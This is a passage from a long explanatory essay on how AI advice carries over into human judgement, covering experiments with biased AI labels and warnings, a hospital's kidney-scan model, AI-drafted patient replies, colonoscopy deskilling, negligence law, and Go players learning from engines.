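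Error rates probably varied widely between people. In the experiment where the average fell to 18%, the standard deviation was 31 percentage points, which suggests that some participants got most of the critical samples wrong while many got none wrong. Noticing the AI's errors was not enough to prevent these mistakes. In the same experiment, 58% of the people who had used the AI said they had detected errors in its advice, as did 81% of participants in the two-order experiment.

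Nobody trained another system on these answers, so the experiments don't complete a feedback loop. If somebody had, the 40/60 samples would probably have done little harm, because most people still labelled them correctly and a network that learns the more common label would get them right. The evenly split samples are more worrying, because a network could exaggerate the modest majority for "positive", as the network in the faces task exaggerated a small bias.

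### Do warnings help?

If people absorb an AI's errors because they trust it, telling them that it makes errors might protect them. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in three experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Each experiment had 60 samples in the first phase and 25 in the second, which participants judged without AI assistance.

The first experiment compared two ways of stating the AI's error rate. One group of students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The true error rate was 17%. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The third experiment also included a control group that read the warning but never had the AI's help. In these two experiments, the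 AI was wrong about the 60/40 samples instead of the 40/60 ones. The table again shows errors on the samples that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What participants read | People | Wrong in first phase | Wrong alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 100 | 17% | 14% |
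| 2 | No warning | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 84 | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI | 78 | 4% | 6% |

The results of Experiment 1 fall in the expected order, but the statistical support is weak. What people had read accounted for about 4% of the variation in their errors (partial η² = 0.043, a measure of the variation a factor explains once the other factors are set aside). Only the "20% wrong" and no-information groups differed reliably, and only in the second half of the assisted phase. The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ reliably there, and no groups did once the AI was gone. Vicente and Matute recommend that developers emphasise an AI's error rate over its accuracy. That advice is sensible and easy to follow, but this experiment doesn't show that the wording prevents carry-over.

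The students also estimated how often the AI had been wrong. Those who had read nothing about accuracy came closest, with an average estimate of 22%, but they also followed its errors most. They seem to have known roughly how often the AI was wrong without working out on which samples.

Experiment 2 gives the best evidence that warnings work. The warned group made about half as many errors, both with the AI and afterwards. The overall difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.005), though it again explained only a small share of the variation (partial η² = 0.039).

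In Experiment 3, the warning had almost no effect while the AI was on. Both assisted groups got about a third of the critical samples wrong, compared with 4% for the control group, which had no AI. This gap is the main reason group membership explained much more of the variation here (partial η² = 0.145). After the AI was removed, the unwarned group still did reliably worse than the control group, but the warned group did not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the bias people acquired. They may be right, but the warned group's error rate was still more than twice the control group's (15% against 6%), and it did not differ reliably from the unwarned group's. The evidence for warnings therefore comes mostly from Experiment 2.

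Even so, this is better than research on repeated statements would suggest, since general warnings made no detectable difference there. One likely reason is that participants here had the sample in front of them and knew the rule, so they could check if they were suspicious, which someone reading an unfamiliar claim about history usually can't do.

Warnings did not detectably help with the evenly split samples in any of the experiments. In Experiment 2, warned participants classified 59% of them in the direction of the AI's error and unwarned participants 66%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Experiment 3, people who had used the AI classified more of them in that direction than the control group did.

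Vicente and Matute point out that a warning can also do harm if it makes people ignore an AI that is better than they are. Their task could hardly have shown this harm, because people who classify nearly everything correctly by themselves lose little by ignoring advice.

### Mirroring a biased hiring tool

Experiments on hiring can seem to show the same effect. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates to interview for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. Each time, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. Two candidates were White men, two were similarly qualified men who were both Asian, both Black or both Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers discarded any shortlist that included the unqualified candidate, so each remaining shortlist had either a White or a non-White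 majority.

People choosing without AI selected a White majority for the well-paid jobs 49% of the time. They then saw recommendations from simulated AI systems with different degrees of racial preference.

| How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 26% | 25% |
| 50% | 49% |
| 74% | 75% |
| 100% | 90% |

People's choices almost exactly matched those of the moderately biased systems, whichever way the bias ran. They differed reliably from the AI's choices only at the two extremes of bias. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead author Kyra Wilson describes participants as "perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases" unless the bias was obvious.

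However, the resistance to obvious bias was slight, and some of it may be an artefact. When an AI's recommendations all favour one group, independent choices can only move the overall rate away from the AI's. Suppose people follow the AI four times out of five and otherwise choose evenly between the two groups. If the AI always favours White candidates, people would favour them 90% of the time, which looks like resistance. If the AI favours them 74% of the time, people would do so 69% of the time, which looks like close agreement and is not far from the observed 75%.

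This is strong evidence of compliance, but the experiment could not have detected carry-over. Wilson and colleagues always put the round without AI first so that earlier recommendations would not influence it. As a result, nobody chose alone after seeing biased recommendations. A final round without AI would have tested for carry-over if it had included a comparison group that had seen only neutral recommendations.

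Following the AI was also easier to justify in the résumé task than in the tissue task. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so a recommendation could break the tie without contradicting anything in the résumés. In the tissue task, a participant who called a 40/60 sample positive went against visible evidence and a stated rule.

Later accounts do not clearly separate the effect of biased advice while people have it from any effect that remains after it is removed. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* cites the hiring experiment as evidence that people adopt a model's biases "as their own". Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, an essay by the experimenters, presents the result as an extension of similar findings about emotional perception and medical diagnosis. All of these experiments found that biased advice changed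 decisions, but the hiring experiment did not measure what people decided after the advice was removed.

Compliance alone is a serious problem for an employer. If a company trains its next screening tool on its recruiters' recorded choices, the old tool's preferences will pass into the new one, even if the recruiters stop following those preferences once the old tool is removed.

### From students to professionals

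The medical students showed at least as much carry-over as most of the other participants, which suggests that a sense of professional responsibility offers little protection. But they were in their first or third year, and counting coloured cells takes no medical knowledge, so their results don't show how long experience of reading scans would affect carry-over. Expertise does not reliably prevent compliance with biased advice. Vicente and colleagues cite an experiment in which experts handling mental health emergencies made biased decisions when a biased AI advised them, and unbiased ones without it. It is unknown whether those experts would have stayed biased after the AI was removed.

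The invented disease kept earlier knowledge from affecting the results, but a specialist would weigh such knowledge against a bad recommendation. On the other hand, the participants had a simple rule that settled every case except the evenly split ones, and specialists often lack such a clear rule. An AI's labels might shift where people draw a boundary more easily when the boundary is vague than when it is stated.

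Participants were not told whether their answers were right after the practice phase. Doctors have outside checks such as biopsies, so errors learned from the AI might fade in specialties where results come back quickly and persist where they seldom do. None of these experiments tested this by varying feedback.

Conditions at work could also make compliance worse. In the tissue task, rejecting the AI's label took no more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data corrected fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. A clinician who has to write a justification for every override also faces extra effort when rejecting the AI's answer.

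The largest gap in the evidence is how long the effect lasts. In the 2026 online experiments, the entire task took about 14 minutes, so participants judged alone within minutes of last seeing the AI's labels. The 2023 paper's description of the influence as long-term goes well beyond its data. Vicente and colleagues call for more realistic cases and a washout period, a break of days or weeks before the unassisted test. But the exposure was just as short, and ten wrong labels were enough to produce the effect. There is already one report of carry-over among clinicians in their ordinary work.

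## Medicine: from one clinic's habits to the standard of care

Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner, leads a clinic at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids) for children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that develops when urine drains poorly. Most cases clear up, but some children have an obstruction that needs surgery. Clinicians watch for obstruction with repeated ultrasounds. They can also order a nuclear scan, which exposes the child to radiation and can involve a needle and a urinary catheter.

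Rickard also oversaw an AI model that predicted from ultrasound images which children had an obstruction. The model was in a *silent trial*, in which researchers run a model on current patients but don't let its predictions guide care. *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, SickKids' own account, reports that Rickard began to anticipate how the model would classify an ultrasound. Over three years, the share of children with hydronephrosis whom Rickard sent for nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%.

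Jethro Kwong and colleagues described the case in *When the Model Trains You* (NEJM AI, 2024). They called what happened *induced belief revision*, a change in clinical judgement that comes from working with a model or its data and can affect care even when the AI is not in use. The revision is *data-induced* if it comes from collecting and labelling the data, and *model-induced* if it comes from seeing the model's inputs and outputs so often that the clinician can predict its answer on a new case.

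Only the model-induced form is carry-over from AI output. The model's first training set contained 1,643 kidney observations from 294 children, each labelled by whether the child eventually had surgery. Working through records like these could improve a clinician's judgement even if nobody ever trained a model, because they show images alongside outcomes that in ordinary practice may come years later. Researchers could tell the two forms apart by testing the clinician on cases that the model gets wrong. Someone who had learned from the outcomes would tend to get these cases right, while someone who had learned from the model would repeat its mistakes, as participants did in the laboratory after the AI was removed.

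It is also unclear how the predictions reached Rickard. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the same model, reports that a separate research team recorded the predictions and kept them from the clinical team. Rickard led the clinic and was also an author of that paper, so the blinding may have covered decisions about particular patients but not everything Rickard saw while working on the research.

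The earlier paper also shows how much the benefit depended on the model. When the team first ran it on new patients, it classified every kidney as obstructed, mainly because it had been trained on processed JPEGs and some of the new images were unprocessed PNGs. After the team fixed this and retrained the model, it caught 97% of the obstructed kidneys in a second batch and correctly cleared 54% of the others. A clinician who had learned to judge kidneys the way the broken version did would have ordered more scans.

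### What one clinician's record can establish

SickKids attributes the fall in scans directly to exposure to the model and reports no other change in Rickard's practice. But evidence from a single clinician, without a comparison group, can't rule out other explanations. Rickard gained three years of experience, and the team's own data suggest that the patients changed too. The table compares the two batches of patients in the silent trial, the first of which dates from late 2020. "Width" means the width of the part of the kidney where urine collects, a common measure of swelling.

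| | First batch (523 kidneys) | Second batch (711 kidneys) |
|---|---|---|
| Width under 6 mm | 30% | 40% |
| Width over 14 mm | 29% | 19% |
| Child had surgery | 26% | 11% |
| Child had surgery, among kidneys 9–14 mm wide | 33% | 5% |

The second batch had milder swelling, and a clinic with milder cases needs fewer scans. The last row is harder to interpret, because surgery became much rarer even for kidneys of similar width. The drop could be due to chance, since the obstructed kidneys came from only 45 children in the first batch and 28 in the second. Children in the later batch may also have had less time to reach surgery, or the clinic may have become more reluctant to operate. The records don't show which of these explanations is right.

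A better test would compare Rickard with clinicians who treated similar children over the same period and had never seen the model. It would also count missed obstructions. Fewer invasive scans are good for children who don't need them, but a clinic can reduce scans either by judging better which children need them or just by taking more risk.

Evidence from a larger group of clinicians makes the carry-over more believable. Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, gave 157 English GPs and GP trainees 20 written cases of possible bowel cancer, split between two sessions at least a day apart. For each case, the doctors estimated the risk, then saw the estimate from QCancer, an established risk calculator, and could revise their own. Their initial estimates differed from QCancer's by an average of 17.3 percentage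 points in the first session and 15.7 in the second.

The shift is small, and no group practised without the calculator for comparison. But it persisted after a break of at least one night, whereas the experiments with invented tissue samples tested people within minutes. Kostopoulou and colleagues describe the doctors as better calibrated, meaning that their estimates moved closer to QCancer's. QCancer is a reasonable standard here, because it is based on the records of 2.5 million patients and the doctors had overestimated the risk in 70% of their answers. But the patients in the study were invented, so nobody could compare the estimates with real outcomes. If the calculator had been biased, the same analysis would have counted the doctors' move towards its bias as an improvement.

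### The moving baseline

Researchers usually measure the value of a medical AI by comparing clinicians who have it with clinicians who don't. Suppose a clinic would have scanned 80 of every 100 children if the model had never existed, and scans 55 with its help. The model's effect is then 25 fewer scans. But if the staff have already learned from the model during a silent trial and now scan 58 without its help, a trial that starts then will find a reduction of only 3. The hospital might then drop the model as useless, and scans could gradually rise again as new staff arrived.

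The next trial at SickKids may have this problem. Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial registrations, lists a study of 322 children under two years old, with a planned start in August 2026. A clinician will draft a care plan without the model, look at its prediction and decide whether to revise the plan. The main measure is how often clinicians revise. Clinicians who can already predict the model's answer will seldom need to revise, and even newcomers will learn from each case before they draft the next plan.

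Another expert, who doesn't know whether the clinician changed the plan, will make the final decision. This protects patients from an unproven tool. The researchers will also measure how well the clinicians agree with the expert. But if the expert has worked in the same clinic for years, the model may already have influenced what the expert considers a correct plan.

Other teams have kept the model's output further from the people giving care. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, for example, radiologists and clinicians saw none of the AI's output during the silent phase. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials from 2015 to 2025, which researchers ran in widely different ways and without formal guidelines. The SickKids team recommends limiting clinicians' exposure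 to a model under test, especially where one person provides most of the care. This is difficult in a small clinic, because the person who knows enough to oversee the model often also treats the patients.

### Labels that carry the model's influence

In the hydronephrosis data, a kidney counted as obstructed if the child had surgery to relieve an obstruction. Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that this label depends on surgeons' judgement, patients' preferences and changing guidelines. They added the first batch of silent-trial patients to the original data and retrained the model on both. Clinicians' decisions therefore fed into a later version of the model, though there is no evidence that the model had influenced the decisions in that batch.

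Suppose the model had influenced clinicians, and they now sent fewer children with a certain kind of ultrasound for scans. A child with an obstruction might then go home without a scan. If nobody operates, the child enters the next training set as "not obstructed", and the retrained model gives similar ultrasounds a lower probability of obstruction. SickKids repeats ultrasounds over several years, which gives the clinic more chances to catch the mistake, but in a specialty that sees patients only once, the wrong label could stay in the data permanently.

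One safeguard is *blinded outcome assessment*, in which the people who decide what was wrong with a patient don't see the AI's answer. The protocol *Development and evaluation of multimodal AI for diagnosis and triage* uses it for eye diseases, where the specialists making the diagnosis know each patient's clinical details but not the AI's output. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, describe a team that needed blinded assessment to update a model for delirium in intensive care, because delirium is a subjective diagnosis and the model's predictions could have swayed the assessors.

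Blinding doesn't undo carry-over, though. Rickard could anticipate the model's answers without seeing them, so the assessors would have to be people who had never worked with the model. A measurement that needs little judgement, such as how well the kidney works some years later, would be better still.

A model retrained on contaminated labels learns their errors. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this with intensive care records. When their simulated clinicians always adopted the model's label, false positives grew uncontrollably with each update, because false alarms were recorded as diagnoses and the next model learned from them as true cases. They also varied how much clinicians trusted the model, and proposed discarding records whose labels looked suspect. *MLHOps* (2023), a review of how hospitals run such systems,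 draws on their later work and recommends choosing the model's complexity and alarm threshold carefully.

Later researchers have paid more attention to the opposite problem, in which a good model seems to be wrong because people act on it. Feng and colleagues discuss a system that warns of dangerous drops in blood pressure. Suppose it raises alarms for 100 patients, 80 of whom would have had a drop without treatment. Staff treat all 100 patients and prevent 60 of the drops. The records now show 20 correct alarms and 80 false ones. A more effective system will seem to get worse faster. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, warn that retraining on such records can remove the signals that made the model useful.

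The two distortions bias the model's measured accuracy in opposite directions. Clinicians who record the model's answer as the diagnosis make its errors look correct, while those who prevent an outcome it predicted make a correct prediction look wrong. A hospital that retrains on its ordinary records may have some of each, and it can't tell how much from accuracy figures alone.

Feng and colleagues say the cleanest remedy is to withhold the predictions for randomly selected patients, though they note that the ethics need examination. Statistical corrections don't require withholding predictions but depend on strong assumptions. Random withholding also has a carry-over problem, because the same clinicians treat both groups and the predictions they see for some patients can influence how they treat the others. Data from hospitals that have never used the model avoid this problem. *AI Tool Transforms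 Hydronephrosis Diagnosis*, from Cincinnati Children's, reports that a later version of the SickKids model caught at least 90% of obstructions and correctly cleared over 70% of the other cases on data from Stanford, Iowa and Philadelphia. As a model spreads, fewer hospitals remain that have never used it.

### When the draft defines a full reply

Surgery leaves a clear record, but no medical test can establish what a full reply to a patient's message should contain, so clinicians can more easily come to treat an AI draft as the standard.

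Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, asked six radiation oncologists to answer invented questions from cancer patients, first by writing replies themselves and later by editing drafts from GPT-4. The doctors' own replies were typically about 34 words long, while the drafts were about 169 words long before editing and about 160 after. The edited replies were also closer in content to the drafts than to what the doctors had written alone. They kept much of GPT-4's general educational material, which the doctors had mostly left out of their own replies.

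The doctors may always have wanted to explain more and lacked the time. Or they may have left sentences in because deleting a correct sentence feels different from never having written it. Cutting the paragraph on side effects means deciding that the patient won't read about them, whereas a doctor who writes 34 words from scratch may not have thought about them at all. Under either explanation, the draft determined what the patient received.

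The longer replies were not reliably safer. The doctors judged that about 7% of GPT-4's drafts could have caused severe harm if sent unedited, usually because they lacked advice to seek urgent care. A 34-word message that begins "go to the emergency department now" is better than four careful paragraphs that bury the advice or leave it out, though someone who had come to judge replies by how much they cover might disagree.

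The study shows that doctors followed the draft for the case in front of them. They didn't write alone again afterwards, so it doesn't show whether 34 words had begun to look inadequate to them. A hospital could find out by introducing drafts in stages, as Wang and Baiocchi propose, and checking whether unaided replies grew longer only in the clinics that had the drafts. Even if the drafts didn't change how doctors write alone, developers who used the edited replies as the answer key would favour models similar to the one that wrote the drafts.

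### Losing a skill or changing a standard

Much of the public concern about AI in medicine is about *deskilling*, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

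The 19 doctors were experienced, and the drop is large enough to lead to deaths if it is real and lasting. But the study was observational, and the two periods involved different patients. In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients even when they used the AI, a lower rate than before they had it. Either the AI helped little and the doctors got worse, or something else changed, such as the mix of patients or the workload.

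If the doctors did get worse, they could have become less attentive or changed their standard for which growths to remove. A doctor who overlooked an adenoma after getting used to a highlighted box would still agree, when shown the recording, that it should have come out. A doctor whose standard had changed would see the same growth and decide to leave it. Budzyń and colleagues measured how often doctors found adenomas, which can't distinguish these cases, though lost attention seems the more natural explanation when the task is to notice small things on a moving screen.

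A lost skill and a changed standard need different remedies. Regular sessions without the AI might restore a skill, but they would only give a doctor with a changed standard more practice in applying it. The two problems also affect later models differently. A changed standard biases the doctors' labels in one direction, while a lost skill may only make them less consistent. But a model trained on inconsistent labels could still exaggerate a slight preference the doctors already had, as in the London faces experiment.

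A laboratory examines the tissue that doctors remove and establishes whether it was an adenoma, so doctors have an outside check on what they take out, though not on what they leave behind. The fall in detection was noticed because hospitals already count adenomas, whereas nobody keeps a similar count of how many letters to patients are complete.

### From habit to standard

One nurse's referrals or one doctor's letters affect the patients of one clinic. A habit has to spread further to become a professional standard. The table shows how this could happen in the earlier example of the eye doctor whose drafts always end with the same list of warning signs, with the list becoming compulsory without anyone deciding that it should be.

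| Step | What happens to the list | Evidence for this step |
|---|---|---|
| Common practice | Most eye doctors send it because their drafts include it | Observed in part: oncologists kept most of what the drafts contained |
| Records and templates | Hospitals save replies with the list as models for staff | Argument |
| Training | Juniors learn that a proper reply ends with the list | Mostly argument, though GPs learned from a calculator on written cases |
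| Guidelines | A committee describes the list as usual practice and recommends it | Argument |
| Negligence law | A patient who didn't receive it sues, and an expert testifies that competent doctors send it | Established law on custom, and experiments with mock jurors |

The first step can fail because many doctors don't use the tools they have. Of the 157 doctors in the QCancer study, 47 had a cancer risk calculator at their practice, and 19 of those 47 never used it. Such tools had been in British general practice for almost a decade. Drafted replies should spread more easily because they save typing, whereas a calculator adds a step to the consultation.

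Guidelines can also have less effect than intended. England's official guidance is based on referring patients whose cancer risk is 3% or more, but only four of the 94 doctors who left comments in the study mentioned that figure. A calculator that shows a percentage might influence doctors to apply the threshold more than the written guidance has. If so, a health service should want that influence, because the software would be bringing practice into line with a standard that people had set on evidence.

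SickKids hopes to place its model in communities without a urology specialist, which could spare families long journeys. Local clinicians would then learn what a worrying ultrasound looks like largely from the model, and they would have few colleagues who had formed their judgement without it.

### What the courts add

Negligence law can turn doctors' usual practice into a legal requirement. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition of the *standard of care* as the skill and care that a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would provide in similar circumstances. If AI output has changed what competent practitioners do, the legal standard can change too, without any change in the law's wording. The paper leaves open whether a surgeon would be negligent for following a flawed AI recommendation,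 or for ignoring one that was better than the surgeon's own plan.

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, argue that the law will push doctors towards deferring to machines. Once machines diagnose some conditions better than people do, a doctor who rejects the machine's diagnosis and turns out to be wrong will have trouble defending the choice in court. Expecting this, hospitals and insurers will steer doctors towards the machine. Over time fewer doctors will diagnose independently, and most diagnoses in new records will come from machines, which will make it harder to audit the machines or notice their errors. Froomkin and colleagues propose changing the standard of care to require meaningful human participation in diagnosis.

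Their proposal has a weakness, given the evidence on carry-over. A doctor who has worked with the machine for ten years may participate fully and still give the machine's answer. Human participation would work as a check only if some of the people involved had a source of judgement other than the machine.

The timing of the legal pressure is also less certain than the argument suggests. While most doctors work without a tool, a standard of care based on custom protects those who don't use it and puts those who follow its unusual advice at greater legal risk. Once most doctors use the tool, that risk shifts to those who don't. The law could therefore delay adoption for years and then make it hard to reverse.

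Experiments with members of the public suggest that jurors give some weight to both customary practice and AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged doctors who followed it more favourably than those who rejected it. When it had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting it gave doctors no similar advantage, so they had little to gain from ignoring the AI in either case.

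In an experiment summarised by 2 Minute Medicine, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. When the abnormality was a brain bleed, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI had spotted it, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. Participants were less likely to side with the patient if they learned how often the AI's alarms were false and how often its all-clears were wrong. A radiologist who overrules an AI is easier to defend if most of its alarms are false.

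People who read a short description online may judge a case differently from a jury that has heard expert witnesses for a week, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. But doctors respond to their fear of liability as well as to what courts do. In the QCancer study, the odds that doctors would change their inclination to refer a patient were almost three times as high when they had initially underestimated the risk as when they had overestimated it. One doctor wrote that a low score from the algorithm made little difference but a high one did. Even so, the share of answers in which doctors were likely to refer the patient fell slightly, from 69% to 68%, because they had overestimated the risk far more often than they had underestimated it. Among doctors who more often underestimate risk, the same caution could increase referrals.

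Courts can also reject a custom. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State held two ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a simple pressure test for glaucoma, although hardly any ophthalmologists routinely gave it to patients that young. English courts normally accept a practice that a responsible body of doctors supports, but since *Bolitho* (1997) a judge can reject one that doesn't stand up to logical analysis. A custom is therefore less certain to become a legal duty than the definition of the standard of care implies. A judge still needs some ground for rejecting a custom, though, and in *Helling* there was a cheap and harmless test for a disease that causes blindness. A court would probably struggle to find such a clear ground for rejecting a list of warning signs.

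### Legal and financial advice

Lawyers had a similar problem long before chatbots. In *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (2013), Gulati and Scott studied a clause about equal treatment of creditors that lawyers routinely put into government bond contracts. Many of the lawyers they interviewed couldn't explain what it was for. In 2000, a Brussels court read the clause in a way that could seriously harm governments in debt, but lawyers kept copying it. The industry widely rewrote it only after Argentina lost a much larger case over it in New York. Templates, junior lawyers' training and the fear of departing from custom were enough to keep lawyers using the clause for more than a decade despite the danger.

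An AI that drafts contracts could work the same way and reach more firms at once. Most contracts never come before a judge, so a missing or pointless clause may do no visible harm for years. Malpractice law also measures lawyers largely against other competent lawyers. The feedback loop should be weaker in litigation, where an opponent is paid to find mistakes and a judge rules within months. When chatbots have invented court cases, opponents and judges have often found out by looking them up. They would be less likely to notice if every brief began to make the same five arguments in the same order.

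Investment gains and losses seem to provide a better outside check on financial advice, but that check can be slow. Suppose an AI's standard portfolio earns an average of 1 percentage point a year less than a sound alternative, and the yearly gap has a standard deviation of 5 points. It would take (2 × 5 / 1)² = 100 years of returns for the average shortfall to be two standard errors from zero. Meanwhile, trustees in most US states must invest as a prudent investor would, and an adviser is easier to defend after a crash if their clients held the same investments as everyone else's.

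Some parts of financial advice are much easier to check than others. Fees are known in advance, and anyone can calculate whether a portfolio puts half of a retired client's savings into one company. An adviser who had picked up an AI's tendency to recommend expensive funds could discover it in an afternoon, but a tendency to recommend the wrong mix of shares and bonds could go unnoticed for an entire career.

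## Go after AlphaGo: learning from a machine that is usually right

Professional Go players have also changed their standards after years of exposure to AI, and the evidence suggests that their judgement improved. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board wins. AlphaGo, a program made by DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and from 2017 anyone could download programs, known as engines, that were stronger than any human. Professionals used to learn mainly by discussing top players' tournament games with each other. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) describes how they then switched to learning mainly from AI. Because players can't consult an engine during a tournament game, any change in how they play there is carry-over from studying with AI.

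### How an engine scores a move

Given a position, an engine's neural network estimates which next moves are promising and how likely each side is to win. The engine then tries the promising moves, estimates the winning chances in the resulting positions, and explores the better lines further. A move's score is roughly the average winning chance across the positions explored after it. If the best move scores 56% and the player's move scores 53%, the player has given up 3 percentage points.

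These scores overturned some old advice. Players often begin with a stone on the 4-4 point, which is on the fourth line from both edges of a corner. The opponent can invade underneath it at the 3-3 point and take the corner, but the defender gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board, which helps in later fights. Teachers considered this a poor trade for the invader early in the game. Baker and Fan (2017) explain in *Innovations of AlphaGo* that AlphaGo left out some of the textbook moves that follow the invasion. This left its corner slightly less secure but made the opponent's wall less valuable.

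The professional Michael Redmond told the AGA E-Journal, an American Go newsletter, that AlphaGo played an early 3-3 invasion in only two of 60 online games, but that even this shocked professionals. In a later series of 50 games, AlphaGo played the invasion about 40 times. The European Go Federation's *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* reports that the world champion Ke Jie was soon using it in almost every official game. In May 2017 Ke played on the 3-3 point at the seventh move against AlphaGo, and The World of Chinese's *the alpha and omega of go* (2017) says viewers gasped.

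### Did professionals get better?

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used the engine KataGo to score more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It covered the first 60 moves of each game. A move's quality was 100 minus the percentage points of winning chance it gave away, so a move that gave away 3 points scored 97.

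The average quality of professional play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–2017. The analysis adjusted for differences between players, so an influx of stronger professionals can't explain the rise. It had no comparison group without access to engines, but slower changes such as the growth of online play can't easily explain such a sudden improvement.

An ordinary move improved by about 0.6 points. That gain is small, but each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so each gives away about 18 fewer points over the opening. Results between professionals wouldn't reveal this, because their opponents improved too. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (TuesdayBornWhale, 2025), a blog post by a competitive Go player, interprets the same data as showing a minimal effect on human performance, despite the total gain over the opening.

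To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the archive. They subtracted the move's number from 60, so a game whose first new move was move 10 scored 50. After AI arrived, players made their first new move earlier, and those moves got better. Adjusted for the player and the stage of the game, they had been about 0.61 points worse than other moves before AI and were about 0.09 points worse afterward. The researchers suggest that AI encouraged players to explore, which may have improved their decisions. Players may also have tested new moves against an engine at home and used only the good ones in tournaments.

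Perhaps players simply memorised what the engines did. Shin and colleagues tested this in five ways:

- They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The remaining moves still improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that was new to the archive, but quality had still risen.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. These improved too.
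- They looked only at new moves that differed from KataGo's choice. These also came earlier than before.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between AIs to the archive, dated just before AI's arrival, so that copied sequences would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole openings, but they are less able to rule out memorisation of smaller patterns. A player can learn the new 3-3 sequence by heart and use it in a corner of a board that nobody has seen before. The whole position will then count as new, even though the player only repeated a memorised sequence. *PGD* (2022), a study of a large database of professional games, found that agreement with AI rose steeply for the first 50 moves and much less for later moves, which are harder to imitate.

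Agreement figures also need a baseline. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, matches AI's choices over 37% of the time. That figure alone isn't evidence of heavy imitation, because about 40% of the moves in Shin and colleagues' archive matched KataGo's choice, and most of those games predate AlphaGo. The two figures may cover different stages of the game, so they don't show that Shin Jin-seo matches AI less often than earlier players did.

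Because the study used KataGo as the judge, it would also have counted it as improvement if players had absorbed KataGo's mistakes. The study of British GPs has the same weakness, but the problem is less serious here because KataGo has shown its strength by winning games. Lantz recounts in *go lives* that in July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the best human player, beat KataGo by two games to one, but needed a two-stone handicap, roughly the benefit of one extra move at the start.

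*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) looked for a change in style by measuring how strongly the fate of each group of stones depended on what happened elsewhere on the board. Since AlphaGo, professionals have kept more of these connected fights open at once, as engines do. But the rise began after 2008, when Go programs still needed large handicaps to beat professionals. Engines may have sped up a change already under way.

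### Better moves, fewer openings?

Players can improve and still become more alike. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied the first two moves of 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. The variety of these openings fell from the early 1980s to its lowest point in 2012, four years before Lee Sedol's defeat, then rose moderately when the engines arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace soon returned to its earlier level.

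Beheim concludes that AI influenced openings only modestly and briefly. But the 3-3 invasion usually comes too late to show up in a count of the first two moves. Beheim found a similar spike in change for moves three to five, but the return to slow change afterwards could also mean that players had settled into new habits. The main families of openings support Beheim's conclusion more strongly, because they are still the ones players established in the twentieth century.

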